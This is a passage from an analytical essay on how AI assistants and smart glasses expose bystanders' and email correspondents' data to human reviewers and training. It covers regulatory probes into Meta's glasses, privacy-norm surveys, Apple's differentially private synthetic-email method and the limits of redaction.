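By 5 March, the British and Irish data protection authorities had written to Meta for information (Figueiredo and Brandstätter, 2026, *Meta faces UK, EU privacy scrutiny after report on AI glasses*). On 31 March, Kenya's data protection commissioner confirmed a formal investigation. The Oversight Lab, a Kenyan campaign group, had petitioned for one, but according to *Kenya Opens Probe Into Meta Ray-Ban Smart Glasses* (Ngugi, 2026), the commissioner's office said it had acted on its own initiative. The office also promised to publish its findings (Tongola, 2026, *Data Protection Commission launches probe into Ray-Ban Meta glasses*).

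Members of the European Parliament also raised the matter with the European Commission. Their written question, *Privacy risks and GDPR compliance issues linked to Meta’s smart glasses* (Holmgren, Van Brempt and colleagues, 2026), covers the lack of consent from third parties and the transfer of recordings to Kenya. The EU has not formally recognized Kenya's data protection as adequate, so a company needs other safeguards to send personal data there.

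In August, the German organization HateAid filed a criminal complaint against Meta, Ray-Ban, Oakley and several retailers, which it announced in *Big Brother is watching* (2026). According to Notebookcheck, German law bans the sale of devices that look like everyday objects and are intended for filming people unnoticed, with penalties of up to two years in prison. HateAid argues that people can hardly tell the glasses from ordinary Ray-Bans. The complaint concerns the disguised camera, so it could succeed even if no annotator had ever seen a recording.

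The most detailed official view so far is the Hamburg authority's 53-page report of 10 September. MLex's *Meta AI Glasses use will usually breach EU privacy rules* (2026) summarizes the authority's conclusion that wearers generally may not record people outside their close family and friends. According to PPC Land, the authority considers that a wearer who leaves training switched on loses the GDPR's exemption for household activities and becomes jointly responsible with Meta for the bystanders' data. Both then need a legal ground, and the authority found that neither consent nor legitimate interests would normally provide one. Bystanders have no relationship with Meta and can't object before it receives their data.

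In 2025, a court in Cologne accepted legitimate interests as Meta's legal ground for training AI on public posts by adult Facebook and Instagram users. The Hamburg authority considers that case different because those users had accounts, had made their posts public and could opt out.

The authority accepts that blind and partially sighted wearers' interest in finding their way or identifying objects may, in a particular case, outweigh a bystander's interest. This seems right under contextual integrity too. Describing the street to a blind man who asks what is in front of him may involve describing Ana, but it does not require an annotator to look at her afterwards.

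Holding wearers jointly responsible may be legally sound, but it would be a poor way to protect bystanders. An authority can hardly investigate millions of wearers, many of whom may not know that the training setting exists, but Meta could change the default for all of them at once.

The Hamburg report is a legal assessment that Meta could contest, and none of the letters, inquiries or complaints is a finding that Meta broke the law by letting annotators see the recordings.

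### The people who had to watch

The work could also harm the annotators. BAKE's *The Oversight Lab has Lodged a Request to The ODPC* says they described it as horrific and traumatizing. According to The Next Web, they could not refuse a clip without risking their jobs, and they had no way to flag footage they believed was recorded without consent.

Sama had a history of such problems. It moderated Facebook posts in Nairobi until 2023, and former moderators sued over the violent and sexual material they had to watch. The Next Web reports that clinical assessments of 144 of them found severe or extremely severe symptoms of post-traumatic stress in 81%. The figure may not be typical of all moderators, since those who were suffering had more reason to seek an assessment. Labelling pictures from glasses is also usually less gruesome than moderation. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*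 (Ngugi, 2026) reports that the dispute with Meta over the moderators' mental health was still going on in November 2026.

The public learned what was in the recordings because annotators talked to journalists, as reviewers of voice recordings had done in 2019. Meta's terms mentioned manual review, but not what the recordings contained. One clip showed a woman undressing. She may never have known about the video, and her husband may not have known that anyone had watched it.

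The annotators took a considerable risk by talking. The Decoder reports that they had signed extensive non-disclosure agreements and worked under cameras, and that anyone who asked questions could lose their job. Some of this secrecy protects the people in the recordings. Sama's ban on personal phones, for example, made it harder for annotators to photograph the screen and share the picture. But a non-disclosure agreement can forbid workers to reveal images or identities and still let them tell a regulator what kind of material they receive.

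An annotator may also be the first person to realize that someone in a clip did not know about the camera. Meta could let annotators stop watching such a clip and have it deleted without justifying the decision to a supervisor. If Meta also published how often they did this, the public would have some idea of how common these recordings are, without annotators having to risk their jobs to disclose them.

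## What surveys show about the norms of users and bystanders

Applying contextual integrity requires some idea of what the norms are. The clearest cases don't seem to need a survey, since few people would say that a contractor may watch somebody's wife undress. It is harder to know what people think of a stranger reading Ana's suggestion of lunch on Friday, or looking at a tourist's picture of her outside a clinic. Researchers have studied such questions for years, but they have mostly asked the people who own the devices and accounts.

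### How researchers measure a norm

The usual method is the factorial vignette, a short scenario whose details researchers change to see how people's judgments change with them. An invented scenario about Ana's email might read:

> You emailed a friend about a recent diagnosis. Your friend asked an AI assistant to summarize the week's email. The company that runs the assistant removed your name and showed your email to a contractor, who checked whether the summary was accurate. Nobody told you. How acceptable is this, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 5 (completely acceptable)?

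Other participants read the same text with "a computer program" in place of "a contractor". If their ratings are clearly higher, people object to a human reading the email, not only to the company using it. Replacing the diagnosis with dinner plans tests whether the type of information matters, and replacing "Nobody told you" with "The company asked you first" tests whether the transmission principle does. Researchers often vary several details at once and separate their effects statistically, because one detail may matter only in combination with another.

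In *Discovering Smart Home Internet of Things Privacy Norms Using Contextual Integrity* (2018), Apthorpe, Shvartzshnaider and colleagues asked 1,731 American adults how acceptable they found 3,840 flows of information from smart-home devices. Two conditions, use for advertising and indefinite storage, made flows less acceptable than stating no condition. Whether participants accepted a recipient could also depend on the condition. On average, they accepted other devices in the home as recipients under six conditions and rejected them under five.

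Such ratings show what people think of imagined cases, and it is a separate moral question whether a majority's opinion binds anyone.

### Smart-speaker owners and their guests

For *Privacy Attitudes of Smart Speaker Users*, Malkin, Deatrick and colleagues (2019) surveyed 116 American owners of Amazon and Google speakers about their own recordings. Participants installed a browser extension that fetched their stored recordings, played five at random and asked about each one. The researchers never received the recordings. They ran the survey in February 2019, two months before Bloomberg revealed that people were reviewing such recordings.

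For 15.3% of the recordings, owners found it unacceptable for a computer program to check the quality. For an employee doing the same check, the figure was 31.3%, about twice as high but still a minority. These figures cover all the recordings, so they don't show whether owners objected more when the voice was a guest's.

Malkin and colleagues concluded that owners were more protective of other people's recordings than of their own, though they also call this a hypothesis for future work. Some owners clearly were, including one who was upset to learn that a company had stored a granddaughter's voice. But of the roughly 52 participants who wanted to delete at least one recording, only about seven mentioned a child as a reason and about four mentioned a guest. Owners gave guests as the reason for 4.2% of the deletions they wanted, which is close to the 4.3% of all recordings in which guests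 were the main speakers. This doesn't suggest that owners were especially protective of guests, though they may have had other reasons for deleting some guests' recordings.

Owners' past behavior is more informative. About 20 owners had come across recordings of other people while looking through their history. Only four had ever discussed a recording with the person in it, and three of those cases involved children.

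For *Owning and sharing*, Meng, Keküllüoğlu and Vaniea (2021) interviewed ten people who lived with a smart speaker and nine visitors. According to the literature review in *Who Cares?* (Frik, Zhan and colleagues, 2025), the two groups had similar attitudes and relied on trust and a kind of smart-speaker etiquette. The same review reports that Cobb and colleagues (2021) studied incidental users, people who encounter a smart-home device that somebody else controls. Tensions with owners often came from worries about surveillance, and the lack of controls for anyone but the owner made these tensions worse. Incidental users were less comfortable with devices in short-term rentals than in their own homes or in homes where they worked.

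*Privacy Norms for Smart Home Personal Assistants* (Abdi, Zhan and colleagues, 2021) is a much larger study, but it covers only data about the person using the assistant. Abdi and colleagues surveyed 1,738 people about 15 kinds of data, varying who received the data and under what conditions, such as notice, anonymity or a right to delete. These details influenced the answers more than the participants' personal characteristics did. In a footnote, Abdi and colleagues acknowledge that users may also talk about other people, and explain that they assumed a single subject to keep the experiment manageable. They therefore did not test what people think when a user shares someone else's information, such as when Ben tells his speaker that Ana starts treatment on the 14th.

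Frik and colleagues filled part of this gap, with new scenarios rather than a strict replication. They asked 761 people in the United States to imagine a smart speaker, camera or door lock that collected data about a bystander, who was a domestic worker, a housemate, a friend staying overnight or an Airbnb guest. Some participants played the owner and others the bystander. Their ratings of how acceptable it was to share the data depended most on who received it and for what purpose. Participants found it more acceptable to share a log of the bystander's interactions with the device than audio or video. How open the owner had been about the device made no significant difference, which is a problem for companies that rely on owners to warn their guests.

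### ChatGPT users and their own conversations

*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) is a newer study of text assistants from the University of Washington and Rutgers University. It surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users, showing each of them 30 scenarios in which an organization received their conversations. The researchers randomly varied seven details: the recipient, its location, the purpose, which conversations it received, whether anyone had asked or told the user, whether the conversations were anonymous, and whether software had removed identifying information.

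The recipient and the purpose made no detectable difference. Participants rated sharing conversations with a big technology company about the same as sharing them with a hospital, and sharing them to train future AI models about the same as sharing them to study AI's risks. Only the safeguards had a detectable effect, and it was modest. With all of them in place, the average appropriateness rating estimated by the statistical model was about 41 out of 100. It was about 34 when the user had not been told, the conversations were not anonymous and identifying information remained. Participants therefore tended to consider the sharing inappropriate even with every safeguard in place.

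Tran and colleagues emphasize consent, but their figures suggest that notice matters at least as much. Participants gave almost the same ratings when they had only been told about the collection as when they had been asked for consent in advance. Ratings fell by about four points when nobody had told them, as is usually the case for Ana.

The survey of ChatGPT users found no effect of recipient or purpose, which is hard to reconcile with Frik and colleagues' finding that these mattered most. The studies' designs may explain some of the difference. Frik and colleagues' participants considered one situation and rated a list of purposes side by side, so the differences between purposes were easy to notice. The ChatGPT users read 30 paragraphs that varied in seven details, so changes in any one detail were easier to miss. They may also have distrusted every recipient, as Tran and colleagues suggest.

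Distrust also played a part in China. *Privacy across the boundary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 412 home assistant users there and interviews with 40 of them. The users thought risk rose sharply at two points, when data left the home network and when the provider passed it to another company. A recording sent to an outside review firm passes both points. Anonymization did little to reassure the users, especially about outside companies, partly because they doubted that providers would really do it.

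Neither group of researchers asked about other people's data, but Tran and colleagues asked participants whether they would let a chatbot read their email in exchange for more personalized answers. The average answer was 17 on a scale where 100 meant strong agreement, and it rose only to 25 when the researchers offered a subscription worth $200 a month. People who connect their mailboxes presumably feel differently. The question was also about "my email", so a participant could refuse without thinking of the people who had written it.

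### Whether users can stand in for their correspondents

If Ben's judgments matched Ana's, a company could survey its users to estimate what correspondents want. Frik and colleagues' comparison offers some support for this, because participants who played owners and those who played bystanders did not differ significantly in what they found acceptable, though they differed slightly in the protections they wanted. But the participants who played bystanders were only imagining the role. Frik and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which just 15% of US consumers owned no smart-home devices, so many of these participants probably had one at home.

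In *Not My Agent, Not My Boundary?*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied personal messages, which are closer to Ana's case. They assigned each of 169 people the role of sender, recipient or subject. For each of ten scenarios, participants saw nine versions of a message and said which ones they would be comfortable with. In one scenario, somebody tells a mutual friend about the new routine of Emily, a survivor of domestic violence. The least revealing version mentions only an unnamed friend with a healthier routine. The most revealing one names Emily and describes her morning jogs in the park, her support meeting and her first therapy session.

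Senders, subjects and recipients accepted about as much as one another overall. When a message concerned a third person, however, recipients minded names and other identifying details less than senders or subjects did. This suggests that Ben's judgment depends on his role. As the recipient of a summary that names Ana, he may not notice a detail that would bother her, but as the sender of her email to a company, he may be about as careful with her name as she would be. A company that wants Ben to protect Ana should ask whether he would send her message to a reviewer, rather than whether he minds what he sees on his own screen.

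Even a good match on average would not make Ben a reliable judge of what Ana wants, because individuals can differ from the average. Guo and colleagues measured how much people in the same role agreed about the same scenario, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Agreement among subjects was 0.37 when a person shared the information and 0.32 when an AI assistant did.

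### Approving what an assistant has written

When Ben approves something, he also has to remember what his friend would want. *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI* (Zhang, Guo and Li, 2024) tested how well people do this. Each of 300 Americans wrote a response for one of six tasks, such as answering a friend's message about a job. They then read an AI agent's response and said whether they preferred their own, preferred the agent's or thought both were good. The researchers had selected agent responses that revealed sensitive information in breach of privacy norms, and they did not mention privacy until the participants had chosen.

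Nearly half of participants (48%) preferred the agent's response or considered both good. Participants then rated how harmful it would be to reveal each sensitive detail, so the researchers could judge them by their own standards. On average, participants' own responses revealed 15.7% of the details they considered harmful to reveal. The responses they approved revealed 55.0%, or 38.4% if "both are good" does not count as approving the agent's version. Only 28% of participants chose their own response and gave privacy as a reason. Most of the others judged the responses by qualities such as tone and wording.

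Two of the six tasks involved another person's private life. In one, the agent helped a friend compete for a job by revealing a rival candidate's traumatic experience. People who wrote this message themselves revealed only 3% of the details they considered harmful, so they seem to have known what to leave out. They were probably worse at checking a finished text. In the other task, a therapist posted about a patient's recovery on Facebook. On average, participants considered this less harmful than revealing their own money troubles or travel plans, which is a bad sign for anyone who depends on a user's discretion.

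The experiment does not show how often assistants write such messages, because the researchers selected the bad ones. The models were also old (GPT-4 was among the best), and newer ones may make fewer of these mistakes. But people may check less carefully if they rarely find anything wrong. Zhang, Guo and Li note that writing a response first may have made participants more attentive than they would be in ordinary use. ChatGPT's plugin for Apple Messages relies on the same kind of check, since by default the user approves each message before it goes out.

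### What device makers ask of owners

Makers of smart-home cameras also leave much of the protection of bystanders to their customers. Liu, Acs and Biczók (2025), in *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes*, analysed the privacy policies of 20 brands of cameras and video doorbells. They write that only a minority mention data about non-users, but their table shows that 11 brands acknowledge it, five partly acknowledge it and four do not. No brand gives bystanders a full set of ways to learn about a recording, object to it and seek redress; eight have partial measures and 12 have none. All 20 explain how much control owners have over their own data.

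A measure rated partial may be only an instruction to the owner. Google Nest received that rating for telling owners that they may need to display a notice or get visitors' consent. Its policy states that "You (not Nest) are responsible" for complying with the law. The security company ADT has customers declare that they have the authority to provide other people's information.

An owner can put up a sign next to a doorbell, but Ben has no equivalent for his mailbox. If he also overlooks private details in drafts he is asked to approve, a clause requiring him to get permission will probably do little to protect Ana.

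### Asking the correspondents

Few researchers have studied people in Ana's position. Chen and colleagues counted 123 cases of involvement across 58 studies, and people like her account for 8 of them, all from six studies. People who use an assistant together account for 56 of the cases. Chen and colleagues also identified 118 risks. Researchers had built or tested a response to 32 of them and proposed one for another 70. The working controls for affected people mostly limit what cameras and microphones capture, which does not help somebody whose email is already in the mailbox.

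The review may have missed some relevant work. Its search terms included "bystander", "non-user" and "third-party" but not "correspondent" or "contact". It also covered only assistants based on large language models, which excluded most smart-home surveys. But 38 of the 58 studies appeared in 2026, and even this recent research contains little about correspondents.

A study could ask correspondents directly by adapting Malkin and colleagues' browser extension. The extension would pick messages at random from each participant's sent folder and show them only to that participant. Participants would therefore judge messages they had really written, most of them probably about everyday matters such as lunch plans rather than sensitive ones such as a diagnosis. For each message, they would rate how acceptable it was for a friend's assistant to summarize it, for an employee or a contractor to check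 the summary, and for the company to train a model on it. The researchers would vary whether the company used the whole message, an excerpt or an inference drawn from it, whether it removed names, how long it kept the text, and whether it told the sender.

A survey would need separate questions about what Ana expects to happen, what she would personally mind, and what she thinks a company may do to anyone. Only her answer to the last question is direct evidence of a norm. Someone who assumes that companies read everything, for example, may expect review and still consider it wrong.

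To test whether users can stand in for their correspondents, the researchers would recruit pairs of friends. In each pair, the user would predict the correspondent's rating of each message, and the researchers would compare the user's errors with those from always predicting the average rating. If users did no better than that, there would be little point in having them decide message by message, and a company might as well set one default for everyone. If they did much better, it would be worth showing them which emails they were about to share. Pairs who volunteer together are probably on good terms, so the study would also need correspondents recruited on their own, including former partners, clients and people who use no AI.

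Ratings alone cannot show whether review would make friends less candid. To test this, the researchers could ask people to write to a friend about something private, after telling half of them that the friend's assistant might pass the message to a reviewer. They could then compare how much each group left out and how many people in each group asked the friend to call instead.

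## Apple's way of learning from email without collecting it

In April 2025 Apple published a method for improving email summaries while leaving the emails on people's devices. Apple would learn which kinds of email people receive and then train its models on invented emails of those kinds. According to The Decoder's *Apple will use your emails to improve AI features*, Apple planned to start with the beta versions of iOS 18.5 and macOS 15.5.

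### Matching real emails with invented ones

Apple explains the steps in a research post, *Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy*. A language model writes a large set of synthetic messages on many topics, without access to anyone's mail. Apple's example is an invitation to play tennis the next morning. Software then converts each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that captures features such as language, topic and length. Similar messages get similar numbers, so a computer can measure how alike they are.

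Apple sends the embeddings to a small number of devices whose owners have agreed to share Device Analytics, information about how they use their devices. Each device computes embeddings for a few recent emails and finds the synthetic message whose embedding is closest. Suppose Ben's iPhone picks Ana's three lines about her diagnosis, and the closest match is an invented note telling a friend about bad news from the hospital. The phone sends Apple a signal identifying that note or, sometimes, a deliberately wrong one. Apple adds up the signals from all the devices to estimate which synthetic messages resemble the largest number of real emails.

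Apple can use the most popular messages as training or test data, or refine them in another round. If the tennis invitation is popular, Apple can write versions about soccer and other sports and send those out. *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs* (Gopi, 2025), presented at an Apple workshop, describes a closely related method from Microsoft Research.

Ana's words never enter a provider's log, a reviewer's queue or a training set. But if Ben's phone always reported its choice of invented note accurately, anyone who could trace the signal to his phone would learn that he had probably received an email about an illness. Apple says the signals carry no IP address and no identifier that could link them to an Apple account. The deliberate errors give Ana some protection even if that safeguard fails.

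### A thousand devices and four messages

Apple has not published the probabilities it uses, so this example uses randomized response, the simplest scheme, which survey researchers have used since the 1960s to ask embarrassing questions. Each of 1,000 devices has a 30% chance of deliberately reporting its true match. Otherwise, it reports one of four synthetic messages at random, which may be the true match. A device therefore reports its true match 47.5% of the time and each of the other messages 17.5% of the time.

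| Synthetic message | Devices for which it is the closest match | Signals Apple receives | Apple's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shall we have lunch on Friday? | 400 | 292 | 390 |
| Your invoice is attached | 300 | 271 | 320 |
| Your appointment has moved to Tuesday | 200 | 226 | 170 |
| I've had bad news from the hospital | 100 | 211 | 120 |

Apple never sees the numbers in the second column. It knows that about 175 of the 1,000 devices would report the hospital message even if none truly matched it, and that each true match adds 0.3 to the expected total. Apple therefore estimates the number of true matches by subtracting 175 from the number of signals and dividing by 0.3. For the hospital message, the estimate is (211 − 175) / 0.3 = 120, while the true number is 100.

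At this scale, the error is typically about 40 devices, so the results can show that lunch is a more common topic than hospitals, but little else. With a million devices in the same proportions, the typical error on the hospital message would be about 1,300 in 100,000, so the method works much better for a company with a great many users.

An observer learns little from a single signal. If they thought there was a 10% chance that Ben's closest match was the hospital message, and then saw his phone report that message, they should raise their estimate only to 23%.

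### What epsilon limits

Differential privacy makes this kind of protection measurable. Dwork and Roth give the standard definition in their textbook *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (2014). A randomized procedure M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Changing one record can make any result at most e^ε times as likely as before, where e is about 2.718 and ε (epsilon) is a number the developer chooses. If epsilon is 0, no record affects the results, so they are useless. A larger epsilon permits more accurate results but lets an observer infer more about each record.

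In the example, Ben's phone has a 47.5% chance of reporting the hospital message if that message is the true match and a 17.5% chance if it isn't. The first probability is 2.71 times the second, which corresponds to an epsilon of just under 1.

Apple's post gives no epsilon, so outsiders can't tell how strong the protection is. They would also need to know how often a device may contribute, because epsilons add up. Two signals about the same email, each with an epsilon of 1, can together reveal as much as one signal with an epsilon of 2. Apple's *Differential Privacy Overview*, an older document on features such as emoji suggestions, describes an epsilon for each "donation" of data and a strict limit on the number of donations from each user. Apple has long experience with the technique, and *Learning with Privacy at Scale* describes how it built that earlier system for hundreds of millions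 of users.

### One person's news in several mailboxes

What counts as one record determines whom the guarantee covers, and developers usually choose the user or the device. This works for Ben, since everything on his phone counts as a single record, but Ana has no record of her own. If she told her news to Ben, her sister, her manager and two old friends, it is in five people's mailboxes. Ben's copy may also be on his iPhone, iPad and Mac, which could count as three devices.

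The textbook result for such cases is called group privacy. Removing Ana's news from one mailbox can change the probability of a result by a factor of at most e^ε, so removing it from k mailboxes, one at a time, can change the probability by a factor of at most e^(kε). If her news is in k accounts, her guarantee therefore weakens from ε to kε.

With an epsilon of 1, the factor is about 2.7 for one account and e^5, or about 148, for five. An observer who initially saw a 10% chance that Ana had sent such news could become at most 23% sure of it in the one-account case, but up to 94% sure in the five-account case.

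The developer could compensate by choosing an epsilon of 0.2 for each account, which would bring Ana's total for five accounts back to 1. But in the example with four messages, it would then need about 40 times as many devices to get equally accurate estimates. The developer also doesn't know how many accounts to allow for, since one person's news may be in two mailboxes and another's in 600.

The factor of 148 is an upper limit, and Ana's real exposure under Apple's method is probably much smaller. In the example, an observer would reach it only by seeing the signals from all five devices separately, and only if all five reported the hospital message. Even if that message were the true match for every device, all five would report it only about once in 41 attempts. An observer who sees only totals learns far less, because five more true matches raise the expected number of hospital signals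 by 1.5, while chance alone typically moves the count by about 12.

The signals also limit the harm because a device can only point to a message that Apple has already written. If all five phones answered truthfully and somebody traced every signal, that person would learn that the owners had received emails about something like a hospital, but not Ana's name, the illness or the date her treatment starts. A model trained directly on conversations could reproduce those details, so the number of accounts matters more in that case. Google, for instance, mentions differential privacy as one possible safeguard when it trains on Gemini users' data.

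News about one person can look like a common topic if it reaches hundreds of mailboxes. For Genmoji, its feature for making custom emoji, Apple sets the noise so that it can discover a term only if hundreds of people have used it. Apple says it uses the same systems to set the noise for email. Such a threshold counts devices, not the people the emails are about, so a school's email to 600 families about a teacher's cancer could pass it. Apple would still learn only that an invented message about illness matched a lot of mail, which would reveal almost nothing about the teacher.

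### The objection that language has no clear owner

Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, argue that language data do not divide neatly into records that each belong to one person. In a table of hospital patients, each row normally describes one patient, and deleting the row removes that patient's information. But an email has a writer and a recipient, and it may be about someone else. Other people may also repeat its contents in their own words. If Ben writes to his wife that Ana starts treatment on the 14th, deleting everything Ana wrote does not remove her news from the data.

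As in contextual integrity, whether a sentence is private also depends on who already knows it and in what setting they learned it. A developer can't determine this from the text. Brown and colleagues conclude that neither differential privacy nor the automatic removal of sensitive details can guarantee privacy as people ordinarily understand it. They recommend training language models only on text that people explicitly produced for public use.

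One reply is to choose a unit of privacy that fits bystanders better than the user does. Researchers who study networks treat people as points and the contacts between them as lines. They can protect a single line, such as the fact that Ana wrote to Ben, or a point with all its lines, which would cover Ana and all her contacts with others. This second option, called node differential privacy, is closer to what Ana needs. It also requires more noise, because someone who writes to thousands of people can affect thousands of records, and the noise has to hide all those effects. Apple (2026) lists *Local Node Differential Privacy*, which studies this kind of protection when no central party holds the raw data, among the papers from a workshop it hosted.

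*It's My Data Too* (Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues, 2025) deals with training examples that belong to several users at once. The developer selects a subset of the data in which no user is linked to more than a fixed number of examples, then trains with a privacy guarantee for each user. For email, this could mean linking each message to its sender and all its recipients. Ana would then have her own guarantee, however many friends she had written to.

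The developer can apply such a limit only to people it can identify. Ana's address is in the "from" line of her email, but her brother may appear only as "my brother", and Ben's message to his wife has no address for Ana. The developer also has to know which records involve the same person. Apple avoids collecting that information, so it could not simply add the limit to its method. Devices would need a way to coordinate without revealing whom their owners write to.

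*Selective Differential Privacy for Language Modeling* (Shi, Cui and colleagues, 2022) protects the sensitive parts of a text instead of everything a person has contributed. This adds less noise and could cover a phone number wherever it appears. But someone has to specify what is sensitive, and Ana's sentence about the 14th might look like a mention of any other appointment.

These replies make the guarantee more useful to bystanders, but they do not answer Brown and colleagues' point about context. That point is strongest against a company that trains on private conversations and presents differential privacy as sufficient protection. It is weaker against Apple's email method, because Apple trains on invented text and Ana's email influences only which invented messages Apple keeps. The invented text isn't quite text produced for public use, but training on it is very different from training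 on her email.

The method still uses Ana's email for a purpose she doesn't know about, and only Ben has agreed to it. Under contextual integrity, the information that reaches Apple matters more than the fact that a computation took place. Ben would hardly betray a confidence by telling a pollster that one of his recent emails was about somebody's health, especially if he sometimes gave a false answer. Some correspondents might object to any use of their mail for product development, but overriding them is much easier to justify here than when a contractor reads the email.

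### What a developer can learn from the totals

Developers can use the totals to correct their assumptions about what email people receive. Engineers who write their own test emails may produce too many tidy business messages, each with a clear request. If the totals show that short personal notes are common, the engineers can add invented notes containing good and bad news and check whether the assistant puts them above the invoices. This gives developers the general lesson they would want from Ben's question about his week, without using anything Ana wrote.

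The totals don't show whether the assistant handled any of those emails well. The device compares an email with a set of invented ones, but it doesn't send Apple the assistant's summary or the user's reaction. If the assistant wrongly told Ben that Ana's sister was ill, Apple would receive the same signal as if the summary had been correct. To find out why it was wrong, an engineer would need to see the email and the summary, and perhaps an older message about the sister that the assistant had mixed in.

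Apple could learn somewhat more about errors in summaries by having phones report the type of error. When a user corrects a summary, a model on the phone could classify the mistake as a wrong person, a wrong date or a missed message, and send a noisy signal about the category. Engineers might then find that one correction in ten concerned a wrong person. They still wouldn't know the cause, but they could try to reproduce the mistake with invented emails about two sisters, or pay people to write some. This would probably work for common errors, but it would work less well for an error that depends on an odd combination of messages in one mailbox.

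A developer also learns only about the kinds of email its synthetic messages cover. In Apple's description, each device picks the closest synthetic message, which may still be very different from the real emails. If the language model has written nothing that resembles the messages between a carer and a patient's family, those emails will count towards some other topic, and the developer may never notice that they exist.

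The noise also hides rare kinds of email. With the probabilities in the example, if one kind were the closest match on 1,000 of a million devices, the typical error would be nearly 1,300, which is larger than the count itself. People who write in a language with few speakers or have unusual circumstances may therefore have little influence on the synthetic data and benefit least from this method, even though an assistant is more likely to make mistakes with their mail. Human reviewers, by contrast, can learn a good deal from a single example.

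### What Apple collects in late 2026

It is unclear whether Apple still uses the email method. In *Apple Intelligence & Privacy*, dated 14 September 2026, Apple says it may use "privacy-preserving techniques" to collect data about aggregate trends from people who share Device Analytics. This data can be about the content that its AI features process. The wording would cover the 2025 method, but the document does not mention synthetic emails.

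Apple has meanwhile begun to ask for real conversations. In its 2025 post, Apple stated the principle that it does not train its foundation models, the general models behind its AI features, on users' private data or interactions. It repeated this in a January summary of its training data (Apple, 2026) and again in a description of its third generation of models. According to MacTechNews' *Siri AI und KI-Training*, Apple added an exception to that description after the end of August for users who explicitly choose to help improve the models.

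Users choose whether to share data with Apple when they switch on Siri AI, the new version of the assistant that Apple released on 14 September. Miller (2026) reports in *iOS 27 adds new opt-in setting for sharing data* that the setup screen offers "Share Audio and Text" and "Not Now". Apple previously used such data to improve Siri and Dictation, and can now also train its foundation models on it. MacTechNews credits Apple with asking openly, but points out that the button to agree is blue and prominent, while the grey "Not Now" button suggests that Apple will ask again.

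If Ben agrees, Apple may store and review what he says or types to Siri. It may also collect his conversation history if he uses the Siri app, according to Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*. Siri can search his messages, so when he asks what he has missed, its answer may include Ana's diagnosis. That answer becomes part of the history. Apple says on the setup screen that it does not link the data to his account and takes steps to remove personal details. It is unclear whether those steps would remove a friend's name next to an illness. *Opting Into Training Siri AI and Apple Foundation Models* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an AppleInsider article that found it unclear whether the "review personnel" are Apple's employees or contractors, though Apple lets only its own employees review audio.

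Ben can change his mind and have Apple delete his requests from its servers. But Apple warns that it may not be able to delete requests that are more than six months old or that somebody has reviewed, because by then it has separated them from the random identifier it uses to find them.

If Ben declines, Siri AI can still answer his question. Apple says it does not store and cannot see the requests its cloud servers process for Siri AI, although it keeps some other data, such as search queries, by default.

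Apple has not explained why it now wants real conversations as well as aggregate trends. A likely reason is that developers have to see a conversation to know where it went wrong. Ben controls both kinds of sharing on the same page of his iPhone's settings, Analytics & Improvements. Sharing Device Analytics, which the email method uses, would reveal almost nothing about Ana, but with the Siri setting on, a reviewer could read the sentence about her illness.

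## Redaction, automated graders and staged data as substitutes for reading real messages

A developer can use Apple's method to learn what kinds of email people receive, but not to find where an assistant went wrong. Finding those mistakes requires comparing the assistant's answers with the messages they were based on. A developer can remove identifying details before a reviewer sees the messages, have a model make the comparison, or test the assistant on messages that people or models wrote for the test.

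One mistake is enough to compare these options. Suppose Ana's three lines to Ben read:

> I'm afraid I have bad news. It's Hodgkin lymphoma, and treatment starts on the 14th.
> My sister Marta is driving me, so don't worry about lifts.
> Could you tell the choir that I can't sing the solo in the spring concert?

Last autumn, Ana wrote that Marta was in hospital for tests. When Ben asks what he has missed, the assistant finds that email and another, and tells him that Marta has lymphoma and starts treatment on the 14th. The illness and the date are right, so Ben has little reason to doubt that Marta is the patient.

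### Redaction

Redaction software traditionally searches for patterns, such as the digits of a phone number, and uses a small model trained to spot names, places and dates. Newer tools use a large language model to process the whole text and identify what to remove, which helps when a phone number is written in words. The software then replaces each detail with a label or an invented substitute.

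In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that developers can use to remove names and bank account numbers from training data, according to Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026). OpenAI says the model takes context into account and can run on the user's own machine. AiNews reports that it scored 96% on a test that counts both missed details and false alarms, and that OpenAI uses a version of it in its own work. A filter that found 96% of names would still miss two in a week of email that contained 50.

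Redacted text often remains useful. *Redakto* (2026), which presents another redaction tool, describes tests in which most texts lost little of their usefulness. But the details that make a text useful can also identify the person who wrote it. After redaction, Ana's email might read:

> I'm afraid I have bad news. It's Hodgkin lymphoma, and treatment starts on DATE.
> My sister PERSON 2 is driving me, so don't worry about lifts.
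> Could you tell the choir that I can't sing the solo in the spring concert?

A contractor in another country probably wouldn't know who wrote this email, but anyone in the choir would, and Ana may care more about the choir knowing than a stranger. The reviewer is unlikely to be in the choir, but could easily find the soloist's name online if Ben's other emails reveal which choir it is and the choir has published its programme.

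*RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 redaction tools prevent such inferences. The researchers generated medical conversations, chatbot sessions and meeting transcripts about invented people with realistic combinations of details, such as occupation, marital status and date of birth. After redaction, they used a language model to try to recover the details. They counted a person as re-identified if the model recovered a direct identifier, such as a name or phone number, or enough other details to narrow the US population to fewer than five people.

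On average, the model re-identified 44% of people when the original text stated their details in a standard form, and 69% when it used slang or unusual formatting. Redaction made little difference when the text only hinted at details, as Ana's email hints at who she is. In those cases, the model re-identified 28% of people with redaction and 32% without.

The tools were better at removing a single direct identifier in standard form. Krčo and colleagues tested four tools on this task, and the best missed 1% of the identifiers while the worst missed 33%. The researchers chose people with distinctive combinations of details, so the rates for ordinary email are probably lower.

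Models that can search the web pose a greater risk. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, linked six of 24 interviews with scientists to specific published works, although Anthropic had removed identifying details before publishing the interviews. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, examined all 1,250 interviews in the collection and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%.

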